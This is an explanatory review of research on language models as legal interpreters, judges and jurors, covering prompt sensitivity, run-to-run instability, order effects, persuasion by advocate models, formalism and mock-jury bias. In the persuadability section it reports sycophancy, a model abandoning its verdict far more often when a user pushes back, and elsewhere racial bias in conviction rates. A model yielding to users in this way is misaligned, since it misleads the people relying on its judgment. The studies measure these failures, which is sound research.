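### Rerunning the experiments

Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which Arbel and the contract scholar David Hoffman tried language models on real contract disputes. One concerned the Famiglios, whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to OpenAI's davinci-003, a 2022 model. At the point where its answer had to name a filing, the model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" as the next word and 0.68% to "first".

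Grimmelmann and colleagues reran this experiment and Newsom's to test whether the results would hold under changes that have nothing to do with meaning. They call it a *reliability gap* when the results don't hold.

| Dispute | Original result | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prenuptial agreement, different model | davinci-003: "second" by more than 100 to 1 | GPT-3.5: "first" by more than 2 to 1 |
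| Prenuptial agreement, different sentence (GPT-3.5) | "the … filing": "first" by 2 to 1 | "the date of the … filing": "second" by 5 to 1 |
| Trampoline, different question (GPT-3.5) | "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?": yes by 2 to 1 | "whats landscaping mean?": no by 6 to 1 |

In the middle row, the user changed nothing, but the model's legal conclusion depended on how its answer happened to begin. The trampoline answers varied in a similar way. When GPT-3.5 ended its definition of landscaping with "other features", it was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. When the definition used the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude the trampoline, though a reader would have seen no important difference between the two definitions.

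Offering the models a choice between two labelled answers made their answers less reliable, because GPT-3.5 and most versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 favoured option A whichever filing it stood for. The order had less effect on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they gave no definite answer about 50% of the time when the spouses were named Mark and Jennie one way round, and about 80% of the time when the names were swapped.

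Some of the choices that affect a model's answer are hard to see. Arbel and Hoffman also studied whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made disasters. They used cosine similarity, applied to the numbers with which models represent text, to estimate how close in meaning various causes of flooding were to the insurance clause. Natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the results, which suggested that the word covers both. Grimmelmann and colleagues then varied two technical settings in the calculation. The four combinations gave four different results, one of them the reverse of the original. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that the original settings appeared only in the computer code, where a judge would never look, though they don't call those settings unreasonable.

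The percentages in such studies also measure different things. When asked how confident it was that an insurance policy covered burglary, GPT-4 wrote "90%", which is text that the model calculated was likely to come next. The 94.72% for the prenuptial agreement is the probability of a single word. In Engel and McAdams's work, the probability is the chance that GPT would say yes, as a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy observes. A judge could easily mistake any of these figures for the share of English speakers who read the words in a certain way.

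Almost all the reruns used models from 2022 to 2024, which developers have since replaced. The reruns are strong evidence against the proponents' published experiments, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Why a reliable answer may not be enough

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that even if a future model gave the same answer however the user worded the question, a court would still need a reason to treat that answer as the meaning of the text. They call this the *epistemic gap*, and compare it to a survey that asks cereal eaters how hot the sun is. The survey could be large, careful and perfectly repeatable, but it would still measure only what those people believe.

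In their view, training on most of the internet doesn't close the gap, because earlier models also learned from large amounts of text and still wrote nonsense. Comparing the models' answers with known ones could close it, but proponents don't always accept the comparison. In 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27 of them, or 73%. He also said he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. If the Court's rulings don't count as the correct answers, the 73% doesn't measure accuracy.

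People accept a judge's opinion partly because they assume the judge worked through the sources to reach the conclusion. A model can produce an equally fluent opinion when nobody has done that work, so fluency is no longer much of a guarantee that the work was done.

Pruss and Allen argue that even if models could one day predict public opinion accurately, someone would still have to decide which context counts. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Supreme Court justices who all professed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 statute disagreed about whether "because of … sex" covers firing someone for being gay. They differed over whether the attitudes of 1964 help to explain the words or only distract from them, a disagreement that no survey, real or simulated, could settle.

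Their other objection is that ordinary meaning isn't a fact about any actual people. Judges who rely on it ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, which already requires a judgment about what is reasonable. Even if it were a fact about actual people, a judge who adopted the majority's reading would be taking a poll instead of deciding the case. A poll would remove the judge's bias, but so would a coin toss, so removing bias isn't enough to make a method count as judging.

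Waldon and colleagues, a team of linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, also object on practical grounds that developers don't optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, and that the text models learn from isn't a fair sample of how people talk. The team also tried to make chatbots give biased readings, and found that very subtle changes in wording, which a judge might make without noticing, could lead to opposite results. Pruss and Allen expect "LLM-shopping" to follow, just as judges already shop for dictionaries.

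### What the proponents answer

Engel and McAdams defend the use of evidence about ordinary meaning with a thought experiment. A judge must decide whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers bicycles. The judge has an excellent survey of the town's residents, but it is missing the page that shows whether 99% or 1% of them think a bicycle is a vehicle. Almost any judge, whatever their theory of interpretation, would care which it was. This counters the claim that public understanding is irrelevant. Engel and McAdams conclude only that a model is one source to combine with others, and they warn that bad prompts produce "a form of junk science".

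Newsom replies that critics hold models to a standard that dictionaries don't meet either. Pruss and Allen themselves describe a Florida judge who in 2022 struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport by choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". By comparison, publishing thirty answers from three chatbots looks fairly transparent. Newsom's argument works best against judges who pretend that dictionaries are neutral. It does less to show that models are any better, since we can't tell from thirty answers to one wording how the models would have answered another.

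Arbel and Hoffman say their probabilities shouldn't be read literally, and that judges should check one model against another. They expect more advanced models to converge. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that models can converge on something irrelevant, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did on option A. Kruse's locked prompt would at least stop a judge from trying wordings until one gave the desired answer. Pruss and Allen object that locking the prompt moves the discretion to whoever writes the prompt and trains the model.

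The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Pruss and Allen accept asking a model about the word "vehicle" as one flawed piece of evidence, but not asking it whether a parent with a stroller broke the rule. Newsom makes much the same distinction, yet his own second question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, was close to the question the court would have had to decide. The distinction is hard to maintain because a definition seldom settles a borderline case, and the obvious next step is to ask the model about the case itself.

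Waldon and colleagues suggest that a judge could also ask the model for overlooked arguments about a word's meaning. The judge can check an argument without trusting the model that produced it.

### Chance, wording and argument

A lawyer who gets two different answers from a model needs to know why they differ. If the prompt was identical, the cause is random variation, and the lawyer can repeat the question and take the majority answer. If the wording changed in a way that makes no legal difference, repeating the question doesn't help. A judge using GPT-3.5 would have got mostly yes with Newsom's wording and mostly no with the casual wording, no matter how many times they asked. But the answer should sometimes change if one side has produced a better argument, because courts hear the parties so that their arguments can affect the outcome.

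In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarised real disputes and asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which side should win. They gave each model exactly the same text repeatedly, with the temperature at zero. Depending on the model, the chosen winner changed between runs for up to half of the questions. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because commercial systems have small variations in their calculations, and one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

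In 2024, Jonathan Choi thought that language models could bring more objectivity to legal interpretation. A year later, in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi reported that their answers were highly sensitive to how the prompt was phrased and varied widely from model to model.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which Oisin Suttle and David Lillis first published in April 2026 and have since extended, comes closest to testing these problems on newer models. They used fifteen appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When the models were given only the facts and the legal question, the strongest ones usually gave the same answer each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92%.

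The two studies count instability differently, so these figures don't show that it has gone away. A model that gives its usual answer 93% of the time would produce at least one contrary answer in twenty runs about 77% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁰). But this much variation is easy to manage by taking the majority answer of five runs, which would match the usual answer more than 99% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also gave the models an argument for each side, then repeated the trial with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, which should make no legal difference. They conclude that the order affected almost all the models more than chance would explain. The evidence is more mixed for the strongest models. If a model gives its usual answer with probability *p*, two runs will disagree by chance with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The last column applies this formula to the figures in the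 second column.

| Judge model | Usual answer, without arguments | Winner changed when order reversed | Most that chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 58% | 40% |

The order of the parties clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, while chance alone could account for all of Gemini's changes. The comparison is rough, since a model may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to read. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, changed its verdict more often than it would have by choosing at random. Some models also leaned towards one position. Claude Haiku 4.5 found for the party presented second in 59% of trials.

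These cases were deliberately hard. A model may be perfectly consistent where the law is clear, as one was in an experiment described in the next section.

### When the better advocate wins

The main purpose of the study was to find out how far a judge model's decision depends on who argues the case. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups of other models, or of the same ones, acted as judges. Because chance decided which side each advocate took, an advocate would win about half of its contests before a judge that ignored the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half:

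persuadability = |wins of A − wins of B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials on average, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and just over 90% of its trials against GPT-4o, the weakest.

A model judge could score low on this measure because it has a considered view or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result. In one version, the prompt contained only the case and the argument. In the other, it also contained the model's earlier answer, with the argument as the user's reply.

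| Judge model | GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o | Changed its answer after one argument | Changed its answer when it also saw its earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the single argument) | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% |

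A single argument changed GPT-5-nano's answer 82% of the time, so its answers were closer to guesswork than to independent judgment, even though it had seemed the most independent model when given both sides' arguments. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept their first answer after the same single argument, which suggests they had some basis for it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the large open models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B, changed their answers in 74% to 93% of trials.

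In the other version, where the argument came as a user's reply to the model's own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way five times as often. The argument was the same, so its quality can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They think that hearing two opposed parties largely removes sycophancy because there is no single user to please. The risk is therefore greater when an official argues with a chatbot about a claimant's file than when the chatbot hears both sides.

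It is harder to tell whether the models were responding to better legal arguments or only to better prose. In one test, an advocate model competed against a version of itself that had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so legal content has some effect, though apparently a modest one.

Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. The models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the models seem to respond to something the graduates didn't value. The graduates' choices are weak evidence, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, and guessing would produce about 90.

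Because these cases have no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whether the persuasion led to better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving the skilled advocate the wrong side of cases with a clear answer and counting how often it won. No one has run the same contests before human judges, who may also favour the better advocate. In a court that used such models, a party who could afford only the weaker advocate would lose some cases that the stronger one would have won on the same facts and law. It is unknown whether this would happen more often than it does now.

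## What language models do when the law and a fair result conflict

Sometimes the law gives a clear answer that seems unfair. Suppose a statute gives benefits claimants 30 days to appeal against a decision, and a claimant who has just spent two weeks in hospital sends her appeal on day 31. Nobody disputes the facts or the meaning of "30 days", but many people would want to let her appeal go ahead.

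*Formalism* means deciding by the stated legal rule alone, so a formalist judge would reject the appeal. *Legal realism* began in the early twentieth century as the claim that judges in practice respond to policy, morality and psychological quirks as well as to legal rules. Realists would expect some judges to save the appeal, perhaps by ruling that the 30 days started when the claimant opened the letter. As Posner and Saran use the term, realists also think that judges *should* depart from the law when they have a good enough moral or practical reason. Other judges take a middle position, treating a rule as a strong reason that a sufficiently unfair result can outweigh. They might excuse one day's delay after an operation but not a year's delay after a holiday.

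Standards give judges more room to be fair than rules do. If the statute required an appeal "within a reasonable time", the judge could consider the hospital stay and still apply the law. With a 30-day limit, the judge has to enforce the limit or depart from it. Researchers who count how often judges depart from the law therefore need to know how much discretion the law gave the judges.

### A war crimes appeal

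In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a simulated appeal that closely followed the case of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army. Perišić had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeal judges overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

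In the experiment, 31 judges each had an hour to read the papers and either affirm or reverse the conviction. The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that did not require the prosecution to prove specific direction, which supported the conviction, while others received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

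The defendant's character affected the judges more than the precedent did, the reverse of what law professors had predicted. When the researchers gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools, they got "diametrically opposed results", according to the abstract reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *Experimental Judicial Decisionmaking Studies External Validity* (2023).

Posner and Saran then gave the appeal to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, running each of the four combinations 25 times. The model received the agreed facts, the lawyers' briefs and the statute word for word. The trial judgment was too long for it to process, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results Posner and Saran report.

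| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o affirmed every time, while the judges affirmed 40% of the time. Across both precedents, the judges affirmed 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's. The students did not distinguish between the two defendants, and GPT-4o affirmed the sympathetic defendant's convictions slightly more often (90% versus 84%). When precedent supported reversal instead of conviction, the students' affirmance rate fell from 92% to 60% and GPT-4o's fell from 98% to 76%.

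Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, but it affirmed three-quarters of the convictions when precedent supported reversal. The precedent was only persuasive, so judges were free to disagree with it, and affirming was not necessarily an error. But the students followed the precedent more closely. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans towards affirming because most real appeals fail. When they repeated all 100 runs later, 24 answers changed, although the overall pattern did not.

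The judges affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction *more* often when precedent was on his side (83%) than when it was against him (40%), which neither respect for precedent nor sympathy would explain. The 31 judges were split into four groups averaging fewer than eight people, so chance may have played a large part. GPT-4o and the judges differed by 60 points in the group with the strangest result, but by only 3 to 16 points in the other three.

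GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students', but its written reasons did not. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its opinions, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed policy (the ruling's effect on future behaviour), while 63% of the students did. Nobody in any group cited sympathy as a reason. Three judges wrote reasons for affirming but then voted to reverse, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes in the data.

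### Telling a model to judge as judges do

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o's decisions more like the judges'. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. Its answer was 18 for three of the four combinations of precedent and sympathy and 17 for the other, so it did not predict how the judges responded to either factor.

Next, the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The average difference between the model and the judges fell slightly, from 21 points to 18, but only because precedent no longer had a clear effect. How sympathetic the defendant was still had no clear effect either. The model's responses often mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.

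Posner and Saran also used the five fictional judges from Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), who disagree about whether trapped cave explorers are guilty of murder for killing and eating one of their party to survive. GPT-4o predicted that in the sympathetic defendant's appeal, two of these judges would affirm the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. The reason it gave under the realist judge's philosophy was that requiring specific direction would make it too hard to prosecute people who support atrocities from a distance.

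Posner and Saran take this as a sign that GPT-4o misunderstood realism and was only finding policy reasons for a result that the law already required. But a sincere realist could reach the same result, because someone who cares more about justice than precedent may well want to convict a general who knowingly helped an army commit atrocities, however much he later regretted the war. The experiment contrasts following the law with sympathy for the defendant, but doesn't account for sympathy for the victims.

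Only one prompt produced a clear sympathy effect, and it was the opposite of what one would expect. When GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing the trial court's ruling, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic. It also followed precedent more closely than before. Asking it to imagine that it was a participant in a social science experiment made no real difference.

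Role prompts have unpredictable effects in other legal tasks too. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of how readily models favour breaking a contract. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised that tendency by 24.4 points in Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5, which already favoured breach as strongly as the test could measure.

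Posner and Saran offer two explanations for GPT-4o's resistance. One is that models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which present judges as simply applying the law. Since the judges in the experiment never mentioned sympathy, a model trained on their opinions would have little chance to learn that it mattered. The other is that developers have trained models to respect the law. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

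The researchers also tried newer models. Of fourteen further tests, which included GPT-4o at two other temperatures, twelve gave results closer to the students' than to the judges', and only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still differed from them by 33 points on average, and from the judges by about 60. A judge who followed the precedent every time would have differed from the human judges by about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent almost every time, even when the precedent supported reversal.

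Llama 4 Scout and, at one temperature, GPT-4.1 did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that these models responded to details that GPT-4o's summaries left out. But they also report that the sympathetic details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Which state's law governs a car accident

US judges rarely handle war crimes, so Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary road accident instead in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had conducted with 61 federal judges and reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*.

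A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full amount, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota has a standard that they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this standard to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. In every version of the case, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other. The researchers also varied which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

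GPT-5, a 2025 model, read the same materials as the judges and gave the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes, gave it in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic person.

| Court and facts | Designated answer | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | No cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Cap | 3 of 5 |
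| South Dakota, both lived in Nebraska | No cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in only 32% of the cases where it was the designated answer, and in 30% of those where the designated answer was full compensation, so the designated answer made almost no difference to how often they used it.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to do justice. The materials described the victim's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cut her compensation by two-thirds. Many real judges have objected to such caps, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. Wanting to do justice differs from sympathy for a likeable person, since even an unlikeable victim may deserve full compensation.

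The evidence for this motive is suggestive but weak. Under the standard, judges applied the cap 17 percentage points less often than the designated answers required, compared with 8 points less often under the rule. But only 13 judges faced the Wyoming rule, so those 8 points represent a single judge. The abstract of Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* reported "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards", but the published abstract describes that evidence as weak at best.

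Many judges simply made a mistake. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who missed the designated answer, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the accident, but the judges should have looked at where both people lived when it happened. Nine of these mistakes led to full compensation and five to a cap, so they did not always help the victim.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also gave the designated answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each did so in 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

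Like the judges, GPT-4o appeared to favor avoiding the cap. It chose the wrong state 21 times, always in South Dakota, and each error avoided the cap. In twelve of those opinions it confused the dates, as many judges had. Confusion alone would not explain the errors, because GPT-4o never made the same mistake when it would have reduced the victim's compensation. Seven of the 21 opinions mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap. GPT-5 showed no preference for avoiding the cap.

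### Whether the South Dakota standard has one right answer

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who missed the designated answer under the South Dakota standard were necessarily wrong. The standard comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of legal principles that many American courts follow. Under it, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is "likely" to be the most significant state for damages. South Dakota's highest court chose the shared home state in two earlier cases, but the word "likely" leaves room for exceptions.

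One judge chose Kansas law even though both people had lived in Nebraska, because the accident happened in Kansas, the car came from a Kansas rental firm, and the victim received all her treatment there. The judge also thought the pair had no special relationship, such as marriage, that would make their shared home state more important. Standards call for this kind of reasoning, though another judge might weigh the facts differently.

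If the South Dakota standard allows more than one answer, only the Wyoming cases show clearly how often judges depart from the law. Ten of the 13 judges in those cases followed the rule, and two of the other three used a "public policy exception" to avoid the cap. GPT-5 still did better, with 100 correct answers out of 100, but the difference is far smaller than the headline gap between 100% for GPT-5 and 52% for the judges.

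GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota also looks less impressive on this view. The model chose the answer best supported by precedent, which is easy to defend. But by choosing it in all 100 runs, it treated the standard as a rule, much as models did when they said that reasonable notice from a landlord was 24 hours. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would choose differently if the facts gave it a stronger reason to.

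Klerman and Spamann recognise another weakness in the comparison between the rule and the standard. The laws of Wyoming and South Dakota differ in what they favour as well as in how much discretion they allow. A judge who thought that the place of an accident should always decide the matter would appear to follow the law in Wyoming and to disregard it in South Dakota, even if the judge didn't care whether the law was a rule or a standard.

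### Error or justice

On one reading, the judges' departures were errors, and a model that avoids them is a better judge. Litigants plan around the law as it stands, and they can't easily challenge a consideration the judge leaves out of the opinion. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who avoided the cap, contrary to the designated answer, mentioned it in their reasons. If they were trying to do justice, they did not say so, and a reader can't distinguish their opinions from ones that contain honest mistakes.

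A study of bail gives this reading some support. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. As Posner and Saran report, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model with the same information as the judges could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety. In this case, departing from the law probably kept people in jail unnecessarily.

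On the other reading, judges protect the law by softening it when it would produce results the public could not accept. The bail judges may have thought that no community would tolerate a system that ignored public safety. The judges in the 2017–2018 car accident experiment may have seen no good reason why a disfigured woman should lose $500,000. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap to protect the right to a jury trial. That decision shows that the earlier judges' discomfort with the cap was not eccentric, though not that they were entitled to ignore it.

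This defence is weaker for the war crimes appeal. Accident law aims to compensate victims fully, but a general's later work for reconciliation has no obvious connection with whether he aided the crimes. That work might justify a lighter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether to uphold his conviction. The two experiments also gave mixed evidence that sympathy influences judges, since it had no clear effect in the car accident case.

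Posner thinks the resemblance between models and students counts against the models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran argue that if following the law more strictly made GPT-4o a better judge, students would be better than professional judges, which they find implausible.

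That argument shows only that strict rule-following doesn't require the experience for which people value judges. Students could be better than judges at following a precedent in a one-hour exercise and worse at most of the other things judges do, such as managing a trial or deciding whether a witness is lying. The comparison also assumes that experience improves judgment in every respect, but experience may also make some judges careless or overconfident.

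### Law or justice, but not a balance

A judge who excuses a day's delay but not a year's is weighing the rule against fairness. Posner and Saran's experiments can't show whether models do this, because they tested sympathy and a damages cap without gradually increasing the unfairness of following the law. Katz and Zamir (2026) examined the conflict more directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, including judges, in six vignette experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions.

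In Katz and Zamir's study, people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the language models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The models can therefore depart from a rule, but only when instructed to, and then they give the rule too little weight.

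This finding helps to explain GPT-4o's behaviour in the war crimes appeal. Telling it to adopt "legal realism" did not change its decisions, whereas a plain instruction to decide according to justice changed decisions in Katz and Zamir's experiments. The results may differ because the instructions were worded differently, or because justice did not clearly favour the general.

Either instruction could be a problem for a court. In the hospital example, a model told to follow the law would probably reject the appeal filed on day 31. A model told to do justice might accept one filed on day 400 if the claimant's story were sympathetic enough, even though the legislature set a limit so that decisions would eventually become final. The official who writes the prompt would also decide in advance how much fairness matters for every claimant, whereas a human judge can decide that case by case.

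Katz and Zamir tried several ways of making the models less rigid. Asking them to give reasons and providing precedents had little effect, although both affect people. An earlier article, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), explains why courts might expect reasons to matter, because writing them should make judges think more carefully and keep closer to the law. This may not hold for a model that already follows the law closely when told to. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people.

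The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good, because two claimants with the same case should get the same result. But disagreement among judges can show that a rule works badly and give an appeal court competing solutions to choose from. If a model rejects every late appeal for the same reason, that warning is lost. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, a law review article, predicts that AI adjudication will encourage a shift from discretionary moral judgment towards "codified justice".

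Outside court, people often choose not to enforce their legal rights. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up contractual rights, and even shared losses, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally right and legally correct. Asking a model to be fair may therefore not make it lenient, because it may already treat enforcing the agreement as fair.

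All three models in Katz and Zamir's experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Better models alone may not solve the problem. In the car accident experiment, the more capable models followed the designated law more strictly, and the apparent bias against the cap disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Katz proposes judging such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. A model could do well on consistency because it is insensitive to the facts that make a case unusual.

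### When the conflict is about a state of mind

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments required a model to work out what anyone intended or knew. The car accident case depended on where people lived and where they crashed. In the war crimes appeal, the facts were agreed and the dispute was over whether the offence required specific direction. The nature of that requirement was also unclear, because one judge described it as part of the *mens rea* but followed a precedent that discussed it as part of the *actus reus*.

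State of mind may still have affected the war crimes results. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked *mens rea*. If so, the details that the experiment treats as legally irrelevant were weak evidence about guilt, and judges who responded to them were not simply giving in to sympathy. Neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave this reason, and it isn't a strong one, because people often regret harm they knowingly helped to cause. But the possibility makes remorse a poor test of whether a judge can ignore irrelevant facts. Caring for a sick aunt, one of the sympathetic details in the car accident case, is a better test because it has nothing to do with which state's law applies.

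In a case that does depend on intent, a judge who dislikes the legal result may be able to avoid it without openly departing from the law, by finding that the defendant lacked the required knowledge and acquitting. Ginther and colleagues saw the opposite adjustment in lay people, who were more likely to say that John knew a fact after they had applied a statute that required knowledge. The agreed facts in the war crimes appeal left little room for such adjustments. Researchers could test whether models make them by changing only the punishment that a conviction would bring and checking whether the model's finding about what the defendant knew also changes.

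## How language models decide guilt and punishment

To reach a verdict, a juror has to decide whom to believe, what the defendant did and intended, and whether the proof is strong enough. Whoever passes sentence must also decide how much punishment the crime deserves. Experiments in which a model gives a whole verdict or sentence are closer to a court's work than tests of a single step, but a wrong answer doesn't show which step the model got wrong.

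### A mock jury of models

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, with testimony, lawyers' statements and instructions to the jury. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model read each version 32 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Each time, it rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict.

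The models rated guilt as more probable than the human jurors did (64 against 59 on average), yet they convicted in only 21% of runs, compared with 49% for people. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required stronger proof, and a rough calculation supports them. If ratings follow a bell curve and a juror convicts whenever the rating passes a fixed cut-off, the cut-off is just under 60 for people, which is not far above the civil standard of proof, and about 74 for the models.

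The overall conviction rate of 21% combines very different rates for the three models. The researchers' regression results imply that Claude convicted in only about 1% of runs, and the other two in an average of about 31%. Claude's ratings stayed close to 62 whatever the transcript contained, so their consistency is poor evidence that it weighed each case carefully.

| Change in the case | Models' odds of convicting | Effect on people |
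|---|---|---|
| Five accusers, not one | 18 times higher | More convictions |
| White defendant, not Black | 1.6 times higher | More convictions |
| Report after 5 years, not 35 | 1.6 times higher | No robust effect |
| Dentist, not landscaper | 1.25 times higher | No robust effect |

Odds make the differences in conviction rates look larger than they are. Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, the odds correspond to convictions in about 3% or 4% of runs with one accuser and nearly 40% of runs with five. The difference between Black and White defendants is about seven or eight percentage points.

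Only some of these effects are clearly biases. Sun and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to infer guilt from repeated allegations, but allegations from five independent accusers are real evidence. Courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may convict someone for having a bad character instead of for the act charged. A long delay can also be a legitimate consideration because it can weaken memories. The defendant's race and job are harder to defend as reasons to convict.

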